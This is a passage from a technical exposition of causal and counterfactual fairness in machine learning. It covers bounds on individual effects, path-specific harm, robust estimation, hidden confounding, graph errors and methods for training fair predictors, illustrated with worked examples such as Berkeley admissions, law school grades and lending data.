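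The rates do limit how many people can be affected. Let p1 be the share of people who would get a favourable decision with A=1, and p0 the share who would get one with A=0. Let s be the share who would get one either way. Then p1 − s would get one only with A=1, and p0 − s only with A=0, so the share of people whose decision would change is

(p1 − s) + (p0 − s) = p1 + p0 − 2s

We don't know s, but it cannot exceed the smaller of p1 and p0. It also cannot be less than p1 + p0 − 1, since the two groups of people with favourable decisions must overlap if their shares add up to more than 1, and of course it cannot be negative. Putting in the largest and smallest values of s gives

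|p1 − p0| ≤ share whose decision would change ≤ min(p1 + p0, 2 − p1 − p0)

With rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the share lies anywhere between 10% and 90%. These are the populations at the two ends:

| Type of person | Fewest affected | Most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable decision either way | 40% | 0% |
| Unfavourable decision either way | 50% | 10% |
| Favourable only with A=1 | 10% | 50% |
| Favourable only with A=0 | 0% | 40% |

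Group rates can therefore prove that the attribute matters for some individuals, but they can rarely prove that it doesn't. If half of each group receives a favourable decision, the attribute could make a difference for any share of individuals, from none to all. The possible range is narrower when nearly all decisions are favourable or nearly all are unfavourable. Berkeley's department F admitted 6% of men and 7% of women. If the same applicants would be admitted at a rate of 6% if all were men and 7% if all were women, an assumption Kruskal would want justified, then sex made a difference for at most 13% of them.

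The same reasoning applies to the woman in the Berkeley model who applied to arts and humanities and was rejected. The model's equations gave her a 31% chance of admission as a man. Suppose we drop the equations but still assume that the committees ignore sex and that nothing hidden connects field and admission. Half the women and 70% of the men choose science, so between 40% and 100% of the women in arts would have chosen science as men. Science admits 80% of applicants and arts 10%, so science would admit between 78% and 89% of the applicants whom arts rejects. Multiplying these ranges puts her chance anywhere from 31% to 89%, so the equations gave the lowest value consistent with the data.

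### What narrows the range

Monotonicity is the assumption that whenever the attribute changes a decision, it changes it in the same direction. In the example with rates of 0.5 and 0.4, nobody would then get a favourable decision only with A=0, and the attribute would change the decision for exactly 10% of people. This is a strong assumption, and it fails for the start-up and for the employers in the large résumé experiment taken together, since some favoured men and others favoured women. Data can refute monotonicity by showing a subgroup in which the effect goes the other way, but can't confirm it.

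For scores and other numerical variables, analysts more often assume additive errors, meaning that each variable is a function of its direct causes plus a background term, the error. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, describe how this assumption makes counterfactuals computable. The analyst fits the equations to the data, subtracts each fitted value from the observed one to get the person's errors, and keeps those errors fixed when changing the attribute.

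Ruth's counterfactual score depends on the equation assumed for X. Suppose the scores of people with A=0 are spread symmetrically around 4.5, and those of people with A=1 have the same spread around 5.5. The equation X = A + U fits these data and gives Ruth a counterfactual score of 4. But the data fit equally well if X is U for people with A=0 and 10 − U for people with A=1. Ruth's score of 5 then means that her U is 5, so with A=0 she would also have scored 5 and the college would still have admitted her. Most analysts would reject the second model as implausible, because it makes the people who do best under one condition do worst under the other, but they couldn't reject it using the data, which both models fit equally well.

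Recording more covariates helps without any assumption about equations, provided the attribute does not affect them. One computes the bounds among people with the same covariates and then averages. Suppose the rates of 0.5 and 0.4 come from two equally large groups:

| Group | Rate with A=1 | Rate with A=0 | Share whose decision would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced applicants | 90% | 80% | 10% to 30% |
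| Inexperienced applicants | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Everyone, ignoring experience | 50% | 40% | 10% to 90% |
| Everyone, averaging the two groups | | | 10% to 20% |

Conditioning on covariates such as age can also raise the lower bound. At the start-up, 15% of all applicants would get a job as men and 15% as women, so without ages the share affected is between 0% and 30%. Among younger applicants, 25% would get a job as men and 5% as women, while among older applicants the rates are 5% as men and 25% as women. Computing the bounds within each age group before averaging keeps these opposite effects from cancelling, and puts the share between 20% and 30%. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, prove for a closely related quantity that conditioning on covariates can only tighten the bounds.

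### Bounds for any profile and any set of paths

The calculation with four types of people extends to whole causal graphs. In *PC-Fairness*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) define a standard in which both the conditioning set and the set of paths can be chosen, as in the later standard by Nilforoshan and colleagues. A predictor meets the standard if the resulting effect is zero or, in a looser version, no larger than a chosen threshold. With a full profile and only indirect paths, the standard covers indirect discrimination against an individual, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues say nobody had studied before.

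To bound such an effect, they replace each background variable with a list of types, each a complete rule for how a variable responds to its direct causes. A yes-or-no decision with one yes-or-no cause has four types, as above, and one with three such causes has 2⁸ = 256. Every model that fits the graph corresponds to some set of probabilities for the combinations of types. A computer then searches for the probabilities that reproduce the observed data and make the effect as large or as small as possible. Both the effect and the observed distribution are linear in these probabilities, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The resulting bounds are the tightest possible given the graph, and they allow for hidden confounders.

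Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a protected attribute, two mediators and a prediction, all binary. When there was a hidden confounder, the bounds for four full profiles all contained the true path effect, but each interval was 100 points wide. For one profile, the true effect was 15 points and the bounds were −45 and 55. Knowing a person's actual chance and nothing about the counterfactual one would give an interval just as wide, so in this test the data added nothing about the individual beyond that actual chance.

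Without hidden confounding the bounds were much tighter, especially for the group:

| Effect, in percentage points | True value | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Path effect over the whole population | 17.9 | 17.7 to 18.4 |
| Total effect, first profile | 34.4 | 8.8 to 50.5 |
| Total effect, second profile | −5.6 | −7.8 to −2.1 |
| Total effect, third profile | 23.2 | 12.8 to 28.5 |
| Total effect, fourth profile | 8.0 | 1.1 to 15.0 |

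An earlier method had given −26 to 27 points for the population effect, which could not even settle its sign.

They also applied the method to eight profiles of age, education and marital status in a standard dataset on adult incomes, with a threshold of 10 points. By their bounds, four profiles violate the standard, one meets it, and three remain undecided, compared with four undecided under the earlier method. "Undecided" is a legitimate result for a regulator, and a single estimate would have hidden it. The main practical limit is that the number of combinations of types grows exponentially with the number of arrows, although Wu and colleagues point out that only the variables responsible for the ambiguity need types.

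### How many people a path harms

Yan and colleagues ask more narrowly what share of individuals a treatment makes worse off, and along which path. Their framework is about medical and social interventions, but the mathematics also allows A to be a protected attribute. Higher values of Y are better, so they define direct harm as the share of people with Y(1, M_0) < Y(0, M_0), and indirect harm as the share with Y(1, M_1) < Y(1, M_0).

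These shares don't add up to total harm. In their example, half the population loses through the direct path and regains the loss through the mediator, and the other half does the reverse. Nobody is worse off overall, but direct and indirect harm are each 50%.

Computing the bounds takes two stages. The first uses the formula for natural effects to find the distribution of each nested outcome, which requires the cross-world assumption. These distributions don't show how outcomes are paired within a person, so the second stage bounds the pairing. For numerical outcomes, it compares the distributions at each threshold. If 30% of people would fall below some level with the treatment and only 10% without it, the treatment must push at least 20% of people below that level. The lower bound uses the threshold with the largest such gap, and the upper bound uses the largest gap in the opposite direction.

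For yes-or-no decisions, the overall rates of favorable decisions are enough to calculate limits on how many people would gain or lose. In the Berkeley model where only men in science have an advantage, 10% of applicants would be admitted if they were all women. If the committee mistook them all for men, but they still applied to the fields they would choose as women, 45% would be admitted. The mistake would therefore help between 35% and 45% of applicants and hurt at most 10%.

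An average effect can reveal little about how many people a treatment harms. In simulated data on 5,000 people, the average direct effect was clearly positive, yet the treatment directly harmed 41% of them. Even unlimited data would have narrowed that share only to between 22% and 45%. The treatment indirectly harmed 22%, a share that unlimited data would have narrowed only to between 18% and 80%.

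The real data came from Moving to Opportunity, a randomised American experiment that offered poor families vouchers to move to better-off neighbourhoods. Earlier analyses had found that moving improved adults' mental health on average. Yan and colleagues took neighbourhood poverty as the mediator and psychological distress as the outcome:

| Share of adults made worse off | Estimated bounds | Allowing for sampling error |
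|---|---|---|
| Directly | 32% to 46% | 27% to 54% |
| Through neighbourhood poverty | 4% to 94% | 0% to 97% |
| In total | 34% to 48% | 31% to 52% |

A total of at least 31% is striking for a programme that helped on average. It counts any worsening, however slight, and is possible only if people with some combinations of covariates did noticeably worse with a voucher. The split between the paths is less certain than the total, because vouchers were assigned at random but the poverty of the neighbourhoods where people ended up was not. The data provide almost no information about harm through the neighbourhood itself.

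### Estimating the formulas from a finite sample

An analyst with a few thousand records has to estimate the ingredients of these formulas, usually with machine learning. The obvious method is to fit a model for each ingredient and plug the results in, but then any error in a model goes straight into the answer. Robust estimators add corrections. For P(D(1, M_0)=1), with women as A=0 and men as A=1, let μ be the predicted chance of admission for a man with a given field and confounders, and let η be the average of μ over the fields that women with those confounders choose. The version that Yan and colleagues use averages the following sum over all applicants:

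- η, the plug-in answer
- for women only, (μ − η) / P(A=0 | Z)
- for men only, (D − μ) / P(A=1 | Z) × P(M | A=0, Z) / P(M | A=1, Z)

The second term corrects errors about which fields women choose. The third corrects errors about how committees treat men, and gives more weight to men in fields that women often choose. If the models are reasonably accurate, the remaining error depends on products of their errors, and the product of two small errors is much smaller than either. Analysts also fit the models on one part of the data and evaluate the sum on another, so that overfitting doesn't make the models look more accurate than they are.

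In the simulations by Yan and colleagues, the robust estimator's bounds for direct harm were on average 31 points wide, compared with 37 for the plug-in method. For total harm in the simplest setting, the plug-in intervals contained the correct bounds in only 7% of 300 runs. The robust intervals contained them in all 300, which suggests that these intervals are somewhat wider than necessary.

No estimator can make up for a lack of comparable people in the data. Berkeley's department B received applications from about a fifth of the men but only 1% of the women. To estimate how committees would treat women who chose fields as men do, an analyst would have to let each of the few women in department B stand in for more than ten men. If no women had applied there, the analyst could not estimate this from the data.

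### Hidden confounders

Analysts can't check for hidden confounders directly, but they can ask how strong one would have to be to overturn a result. Kilbertus and colleagues did this for counterfactual fairness, using a predictor of first-year law school grades with race as the protected attribute. The predictor used only the error terms for each student's earlier grades and admission test score, which race does not affect if the model is right.

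They then supposed that the model had missed a hidden factor influencing both grades and test scores, so that the two errors had a correlation p. For each value of p, they refitted the equations, calculated what every student's grades and scores would have been with a different race, and fed these into the original predictor. The average squared change in the prediction measures how unfair the supposedly fair predictor would be. An expert has to judge how large a correlation is plausible, because the data can't determine it.

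Unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, grew slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the first rise comes from a slightly misspecified model and the last from numerical problems. Negative correlations produced less unfairness than positive ones. At every level, the measured unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that left it out. But the comparison isn't quite equivalent, because Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, rather than by changing anyone's race.

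With more than two variables, setting every correlation to its maximum does not always produce the worst case. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that searches for the worst combination of correlations within a limit. They applied it to a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, with three measures of job satisfaction as the mediators.

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) applied the idea to loan audits in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*. They simulated 10,000 applicants, matched to summary figures from the Palestine Monetary Authority, and measured the share whose decision would change if their sex changed only along forbidden paths. When the simulation included direct discrimination, the share was 43%. They then added a hidden confounder of increasing strength and refitted the model. At the strongest setting, the lower end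 of the confidence interval was still about 21%, above their compliance threshold of 5%.

They also report a share of 20% for the direct path in a real dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, where approval rates for men and women differ by 9 percentage points. Gains and losses cancel out in a gap between rates, while their measure counts every changed decision, so their figure will often be larger even if both are right. The difference therefore doesn't support their conclusion that ordinary fairness measures understate the harm. Like Ruth's counterfactual score, their figure also depends on the equations they fitted.

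### Errors in the graph

Mistakes in the graph can do more damage than hidden confounders. When Kareem and Çeliktaş left out the arrow from sex to the decision, the measured share fell from 43% to 1.2%, and the audit missed the discrimination. Adding an incorrect arrow raised the share only to 44.5%. This difference is expected because omitting an arrow assumes that an effect is zero, while including it allows the effect to be estimated from the data. An institution that draws its own graph therefore has an incentive to leave arrows out.

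Misclassifying a variable is harder to guard against, since analysts cannot use data to settle disputes like the one over zip codes. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants in one district and 40% in another, regardless of race. A quarter of white applicants and three quarters of Black applicants live in the second district, so the lender approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants overall. If the analyst treats district as a confounder, the adjustment formula compares applicants within each district and gives a total effect of zero. If district is a mediator, there is nothing to adjust for and the total effect is 20 percentage points.

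Analysts can also include their uncertainty about the graph in the result. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, use an algorithm to list the graphs compatible with the data, then discard those that contradict what is known about the subject. For each remaining graph, they sample many models that fit the data, calculate the fairness measure in each, and report the range. The ends of that range deserve more trust than its average, because when the data fit several models equally well, the average depends on how likely the analyst assumed each model to be beforehand.

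When applied to COMPAS, the method detected that being old rather than young directly lowers a defendant's risk score. It also detected a positive spurious effect for African-American defendants compared with everyone else. This spurious effect does not show that any defendant would have received a lower score had their race been different.

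## Building predictors that meet each standard

A designer starts with a standard and looks for the most accurate predictor that meets it, whereas an auditor measures the effects of an existing decision rule.

Suppose a college wants to predict applicants' grades Y from their sex A and a test score M. Let A be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let

M = A + U_M

Y = A + M + U_Y

where U_M and U_Y are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The most accurate prediction is A + M. It is 2 points higher for a person with A = 1 than it would be for the same person with A = 0, one point directly and one through the test score.

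The table compares this prediction with four alternatives. Each also includes a constant that makes the average prediction correct. The last column shows how much the mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) exceeds its minimum of 1.

| Prediction | Direct effect of A | Effect through the score | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + M | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2M | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
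| M | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| M − A | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same for everyone | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the college deletes A from its data, ordinary regression gives 1.2M, with a larger weight on the score M because it partly stands in for A. Using M itself as the prediction removes the direct effect but leaves the indirect effect unchanged. The predictor M − A equals U_M, so it is counterfactually fair, but only because the two effects cancel within each person, as they did at the company that underpaid women for their work. A linear rule that removes each effect separately has to ignore the score.

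### Limiting an average effect

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) train predictors to meet a group-level standard. They choose the parameters that make the observed data most likely while keeping the estimated effect along unfair paths between two limits. If the model is linear and only the direct path is unfair, that effect is the coefficient on A. Setting both limits to zero then means dropping A and refitting, which gives 1.2M in the college example.

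The fitted model describes what Nabi and Shpitser call a "fair world", as close as possible to the real one but with the unfair effect removed. But new applicants come from the real world, where test scores may be distributed differently. They therefore ignore any part of an applicant's record whose distribution the training has altered, and average over its possible values instead. With the standard formula for the natural direct effect, training can alter the models of both the outcome and the mediators, so the prediction uses only A and the confounders. The college example has no confounders, so all applicants of the same sex would get the same prediction, whatever their test scores. Nabi and Shpitser accept that this loses information and consider some loss unavoidable.

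They applied the approach to reoffending in the COMPAS data, counting the direct path from race as unfair and the path through prior convictions as fair. Without a constraint, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Restricting this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. When they instead dropped race from the model, accuracy was 64.0%.

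If the data cannot identify the unfair effect, Nabi and Shpitser advise against changing the graph to make the effect identifiable, which they call "redefining success". One alternative is to constrain a larger set of paths whose combined effect is identifiable. This works only if the effects along those paths all have the same sign, since otherwise they could cancel out.

Effects can also cancel between people, as at the start-up that favours younger men and older women. The designer can rule out such a policy by imposing the limit within each age group, which means constraining a conditional path-specific effect.

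### Predicting from what the attribute does not affect

For counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues start from a simple result: any function of variables that the attribute does not affect is counterfactually fair. Those variables may include background variables, which the designer has to infer. Their training method has four steps:

1. Fit a causal model of the observed variables.
2. For each person in the training data, draw several values of the background variables U from their distribution given that person's X and A.
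3. Train a predictor of the outcome on these values and on any observed variables that the attribute does not affect.
4. For a new person, average the predictor's output over the distribution of U given their X and A.

"Counterfactual Fairness" describes three levels of assumptions. Level 1 uses only observed variables that the attribute does not affect, so the designer needs to know little beyond which variables those are. Often few or none exist, because race and sex affect so much of what institutions record. Level 2 adds hidden variables, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the observed ones with some randomness. Level 3 assumes additive errors, which the designer can calculate exactly for each person and use as inputs. In the college example, Level 1 leaves no inputs, and Level 3 gives the input M − A.

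A counterfactually fair predictor may therefore need the protected attribute as an input. Take the insurer whose customers of one race prefer red cars. In a linear model, a regression of accidents on both colour and race is counterfactually fair, because the coefficient on race cancels the effect of race on colour. A regression on colour alone is not. (The same shortcut fails at the college, where sex and the score themselves affect grades.)

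Predicting with M − A can look like direct discrimination. Ruth (A = 1) and Clara (A = 0) both scored 5, but the predictor gives Ruth a 4 and Clara a 5. An auditor checking for disparate treatment would object to this difference, but counterfactual fairness requires it if the causal model is right.

### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from race, sex, earlier college grades and law school admission test score. They assumed that race and sex affect both the earlier grades and the test score, which ruled out Level 1.

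Their Level 2 model has one hidden variable, knowledge, which influences earlier grades, test scores and first-year grades but is independent of race and sex. For Level 3, they predicted earlier grades and test scores from race and sex, and used what was left over. They trained on 80% of the students and tested on the rest:

| Predictor | Inputs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Race, sex, earlier grades, test score | 0.873 |
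| Unaware | Earlier grades, test score | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | Errors in earlier grades and test score | 0.918 |

The two fair predictors had errors 5% to 6% larger than the full one. Level 3 did better than Level 2 because its stronger assumptions let it extract more information from each student's record. Without a comparison to a predictor that predicts the same grade for everyone, the figures don't show how much useful information the fair predictors kept.

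To test fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the Level 2 model was true, used it to generate data for students with their actual race and sex and for the same students with race or sex changed, and compared the predictions. The full predictor's predictions changed with race but hardly with sex, because sex had little effect on grades and scores in the fitted model. The unaware predictor showed the same pattern, with smaller changes.

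If the causal model is right, the experiment shows that leaving out race does not achieve counterfactual fairness, and it gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by achieving it. The experiment can't show that the fair predictors are fair to real students. Kusner and colleagues reply that tests of causal methods usually assume a true model, and that they aimed to see how the method behaves with a finite sample.

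The assumption matters most for the hidden variables. A second example, about police stops in New York, uses a model with a single hidden factor called "Criminality", which is assumed to be independent of race. Any predictor using only this factor would count as counterfactually fair, whatever the factor measures. The paper presents the model as an illustration, without claiming that it has a solid theoretical basis.

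### Averaging over what the data do not reveal

A function of the true U is counterfactually fair, but nobody observes U, so the fourth step of the method averages over its possible values given X and A. That average can change with the attribute even when U does not, so it may not be counterfactually fair.

Suppose half of all applicants are ready for college (U = 1) and half are not (U = 0), whatever their sex. A pass-or-fail test gives the right answer for 90% of applicants with A = 0 but only 70% of those with A = 1. A predictor that simply outputs U would be fair. The reported averages are:

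| Test result | Reported prediction with A = 0 | Reported prediction with A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Fail | 0.1 | 0.3 |

An applicant who would pass either way gets a prediction of 0.9 if A = 0 and 0.7 if A = 1. The average prediction is 0.5 in both groups, but if the college admits everyone with a prediction of at least 0.8, it admits half the applicants with A = 0 and none with A = 1.

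Kusner and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that the distribution of U typically depends on A, and so does a prediction averaged over U. They describe this as a comparison across individuals, not within one. In the example, though, the prediction changes for the same applicant.

The gap closes if X and A determine U, which additive errors ensure at Level 3. It can remain at Level 2. In the law school model, for example, test scores have more random variation when their expected value is higher, so race and sex can affect how precisely a score reflects a student's knowledge.

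### Correcting the mediators

When only some paths are unfair, removing every effect of the attribute discards information that the designer is entitled to use. Chiappa's method, from *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), instead corrects the variables that the attribute affects along unfair paths. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) describes the general procedure, in which the predictor uses variables the attribute does not affect, variables it affects only along fair paths, and corrected versions of the rest.

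The earlier linear example shows how a correction works. Schooling was Q = −2A + U_Q, the test result was T = −3A + 1.5Q + U_T, and the score was A + 2Q + T. An applicant with A = 1, schooling of 8 and a test result of 14 has a score of 31. Suppose the direct path from A to the score and the path through the test alone are unfair, and every path through schooling is fair.

1. Infer the applicant's error in the test equation: 14 + 3 − 12 = 5.
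2. Recompute the test with A = 0 but the applicant's actual schooling: 12 + 5 = 17.
3. Recompute the score with A = 0, actual schooling and the corrected test: 16 + 17 = 33.

The correction returns the 2 points that the applicant lost along unfair paths, but not the 7 lost through schooling.

*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the first step needs an explicit equation with an error term. For more complicated relationships, Chiappa's method infers hidden variables from the data and penalises any dependence between them and the protected attribute. Discussing a similar technique, Kusner and colleagues caution that such a penalty is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness, because a causal mechanism has to justify the hidden variables.

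### Limiting how many people a rule treats unfairly

Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, look for a middle way. They want protection for individuals without having to assume a form for the equations. They define the probability of individual unfairness as the share of people whose decision would change if the attribute changed along the unfair paths. No data can reveal this share exactly, so they limit an upper bound on it. Let p0 be the rate of favourable decisions with A = 0, and p1 the rate after the change along the unfair paths. Then

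share treated unfairly ≤ 2 × [p1(1 − p0) + p0(1 − p1)]

The expression in square brackets is what the share would be if each person's two decisions were independent. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to this expression, which the designer can estimate by weighting the observed data. Chikahara and colleagues also give a version for hidden confounders, which replaces the two rates with bounds on them.

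The penalty rules out the cases that an average misses. If both rates are 50%, the average effect is zero but the bound is 100%, since every decision might change. However, the bound is small only when both rates are near 0% or both are near 100%. If the rates are equal, the college would have to admit fewer than about 2.6% of applicants or more than about 97.4% to guarantee that at most 10% of people are treated unfairly. The tighter bound derived earlier for two known rates would change these limits to 5% and 95%. A college that admits half its applicants without using anything on an unfair path treats nobody unfairly, but the formula still gives a bound of 100%.

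Chikahara and colleagues compared five methods on a dataset of German borrowers and on the standard dataset of adult incomes:

| Method | Accuracy, borrowers | Accuracy, incomes |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 81.0% | 83.2% |
| Limit on the average effect (Nabi and Shpitser) | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| Corrected mediators (Chiappa and Gillam) | 76.0% | 73.4% |
| Limit on the share treated unfairly | 75.0% | 75.2% |
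| Dropping every input on an unfair path | 73.0% | 74.7% |

The paper describes its method's loss of accuracy as slight. But about three quarters of the people in the income data earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would be about 75% accurate. None of the three methods that aim at individual fairness clearly beats that. This is to be expected for the new method, because its penalty favors giving everyone the same decision.

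The fairness results are more favourable. On simulated data, where the true equations are known, the new method brought the share of people treated unfairly close to zero. Limiting the average effect did not, even though the average itself was near zero. Correcting the mediators also left large differences between people with different characteristics, because the simulated errors were multiplied by other variables rather than added to them. When the errors were additive, both individual-level methods worked.

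### The dispute over demographic parity

At the college, M − A has the same distribution for both sexes, so it satisfies demographic parity as well as counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if X and A determine every background variable it uses, and if any observed variables it uses are independent of A given those background variables. They call counterfactual fairness a "counterfactual analog" of demographic parity.

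The pass-or-fail test violates the first condition, and the college admitted nobody with A = 1. A predictor that uses only age violates the second if age is associated with race. This predictor is counterfactually fair because race does not affect age, but its average predictions differ between racial groups.

Rosenblatt and Witter go further and treat the two standards as basically equivalent. As evidence, they compared three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness with three simple benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks beat all three algorithms in fairness, accuracy and efficiency on several datasets. These two also preserve the order of individuals within each protected group, which Rosenblatt and Witter propose as a separate fairness goal.

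The college example suggests why simple methods can do so well. A is the same for everyone of one sex, so ranking applicants within each sex by M − A gives the same order as ranking them by test score. A college that admits the top half of each sex by score therefore makes the same decisions it would make using a counterfactually fair predictor, without needing a causal model.

But it makes these decisions only if changing someone's sex would preserve their rank. In the alternative model that fit Ruth's data equally well, scores were U for people with A = 0 and 10 − U for people with A = 1, so everyone in the top half with A = 0 would be in the bottom half with A = 1. The college would still satisfy demographic parity, but changing an applicant's sex would reverse every decision.

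Silva accepts that a strict form of counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, but objects that Rosenblatt and Witter treat this form as all of counterfactual fairness and say nothing about path-specific versions. Those versions can differ sharply from demographic parity. For example, if the path through the test score is fair, the college may predict M, which leaves a one-point gap between the sexes. Silva also notes that a paper Rosenblatt and Witter cite in support mentions demographic parity only in a counterexample, where demographic parity holds but counterfactual fairness fails because the causal model is wrong.

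Even so, the benchmarks make it harder to justify a complicated algorithm for counterfactual fairness. If the causal model only shifts each group's scores by a constant, ranking within groups achieves the same result, and the designer should explain what the model adds.

### Accuracy costs path by path

A designer may want to know which part of a fairness requirement reduces accuracy the most. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, define the path-specific excess loss as the increase in prediction error from removing one more effect. Effects that the designer considers fair must be as large in the predictions as in the outcome, which excludes rules like 1.2M.

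At the college, removing the direct effect first adds 0.25 to the squared error, and then removing the effect through the score adds 1.75. In the opposite order, removing the effect through the score adds 1.25, and then removing the direct effect adds 0.75. Plečko and Bareinboim average over all orders, which gives 0.5 for the direct effect and 1.5 for the effect through the score. Each removal closes one point of the gap between the sexes, so removing the direct effect adds a third as much error per point closed.

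They found a similar pattern in the census data on government salaries. Removing the indirect effect reduced accuracy the most, and removing the direct effect reduced the pay gap the most for each unit of added error. They conclude that fairness and accuracy are "almost always in tension". However, the amount of accuracy lost depends on the standard. Removing both effects separately with a linear rule adds 2 to the college's error, while counterfactual fairness, which lets the effects cancel, adds only 1.

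To train such predictors, Plečko and Bareinboim add a penalty for each average effect that misses its target. They search for the smallest penalty weight at which statistical tests on separate data no longer detect a violation. Passing these tests is weaker evidence that a predictor meets the standard when the separate dataset is small, because the tests are less likely to detect a violation.

*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to continuous attributes such as age. It uses derivatives, which measure how fast the prediction changes as an input changes, instead of comparing two values of the attribute. The method first trains an ordinary neural network, then adjusts it to bring the derivative along unfair paths to zero while keeping the derivatives along fair paths as they were.

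Edström and colleagues prove that a predictor can meet both goals exactly only if the attribute and the fair input do not interact. In the Berkeley model where only men in science have an advantage, choosing science raises a man's chance of admission by 70 percentage points but doesn't change a woman's. A predictor that doesn't use sex directly has to give the choice of science the same effect for both, so it cannot reproduce this difference. They call the absence of interaction a strong assumption in practice, and let the designer decide how to weigh the two goals when that assumption fails.

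In a linear simulation by Edström and colleagues, networks trained only to remove the direct effect shifted part of it onto correlated inputs, whose weights fell from 1 to about 0.5. This made them more accurate than networks trained to preserve the fair effects as well. Under that simulation's equations and with unlimited data, dropping the attribute and refitting the other weights would add 0.6 to the squared error, while dropping it and keeping the other weights at 1 would add 2. Edström and colleagues consider some loss of accuracy desirable because accuracy is measured against recorded outcomes, which are themselves biased.

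The recent method that takes the least work also removes the least of the attribute's effect. In *CAFP*, Arévalo and Oliva (2026) run an existing program twice for each person, once with each value of the attribute, and average the two predictions. In the college example, this turns A + M into M plus a constant, so the effect through the score remains. They describe their use of "counterfactual" as purely operational because the person's other characteristics stay the same.

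On three standard datasets, accuracy stayed within 0.5 percentage points of the original, and the gap in favourable predictions shrank by up to 38%. Arévalo and Oliva also state that the remaining difference in error rates between groups is at most half the average change in prediction when the attribute is flipped. This can't be true in general. If a program never uses the attribute, flipping it changes no predictions, so the limit would be zero, but the program can still make more mistakes about one group than the other.

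*Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) addresses data divided among institutions, such as a bank, an employer and a credit bureau that jointly train a lending model. The method generates an altered version of each person's record, changing only the mediators that a stated policy permits, and penalises the model if its prediction changes. It reduced the rate at which individual decisions flipped by up to 98% compared with other methods, with equal or better accuracy.

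That need not contradict the trade-off Plečko and Bareinboim found, because the two papers measure different things. Wasif and colleagues sort the inputs by statistical screening and policy review, without a causal graph, and do not claim to remove every effect that passes through the mediators. A low flip rate means that decisions are stable under the alterations the policy allows, which is a weaker property than counterfactual fairness.

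## Which decision rules each standard permits

A college that can predict every applicant's grades still has to decide whom to admit, usually with fewer places than applicants. Its fairness standard determines which admission rules it may use.

Suppose two groups of 500 people each apply for 400 places at a college. The college knows each applicant's group and whether they scored high or low on a test. In group 0, 60% score high, compared with 40% in group 1. Group membership causes the whole difference, so 60% of all applicants would score high if they belonged to group 0, and 40% if they belonged to group 1. High scorers graduate with probability 0.8 and low scorers with probability 0.4, whatever their group.

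The college considers three rules. A lottery gives everyone a 40% chance of admission. A score-only rule gives each high scorer an 80% chance and admits no low scorers. A group-specific rule admits all high scorers in group 1, a random two thirds of high scorers in group 0, and no low scorers.

| | Lottery | Score alone | Group-specific rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected graduates | 240 | 320 | 320 |
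| Admitted from group 1 | 200 | 160 | 200 |
| No average total effect | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| No total effect given each person's profile | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| No direct effect | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Using the score alone, the college would admit 48% of applicants if they all belonged to group 0 and 32% if they all belonged to group 1. Group-specific rates bring both figures to 40%, but they require the college to use group membership directly. If the college mistook the applicants in group 0 for members of group 1, it would admit all their high scorers, and the admission rate in group 0 would rise from 40% to 60%.

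"No total effect given each person's profile" is counterfactual fairness, where the profile consists of an applicant's group and score. Whether a rule meets it depends on how each person's score would change with their group. Suppose nobody would score higher in group 1 than in group 0. This is the mildest possibility, because it changes the fewest scores: 40% of applicants would score high in either group, 20% would score high only in group 0, and 40% would score low in either. Even then, only the lottery is left:

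1. High scorers in group 1 would also score high in group 0, so high scorers need the same chance of admission in both groups. Call it h.
2. Low scorers in group 0 would also score low in group 1, so low scorers need the same chance in both groups. Call it l.
3. A third of the high scorers in group 0 would score low in group 1. As members of group 1, the high scorers in group 0 would therefore have an average chance of (2/3)h + (1/3)l. This must equal h, so h = l.

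With 400 places, everyone's chance is 40%. Other assumptions about the scores lead to the same result, unless changing groups would reverse everyone's score. Even then, no permitted rule produces more than 240 graduates.

Group-specific rates fail because a high scorer in group 1 is certain to be admitted but would have only a two-thirds chance if they were in group 0. These rates do satisfy demographic parity, which Rosenblatt and Witter consider basically equivalent to counterfactual fairness. At this college, the choice between the two standards makes a difference of 80 graduates.

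### When a rule must ignore everything the attribute affects

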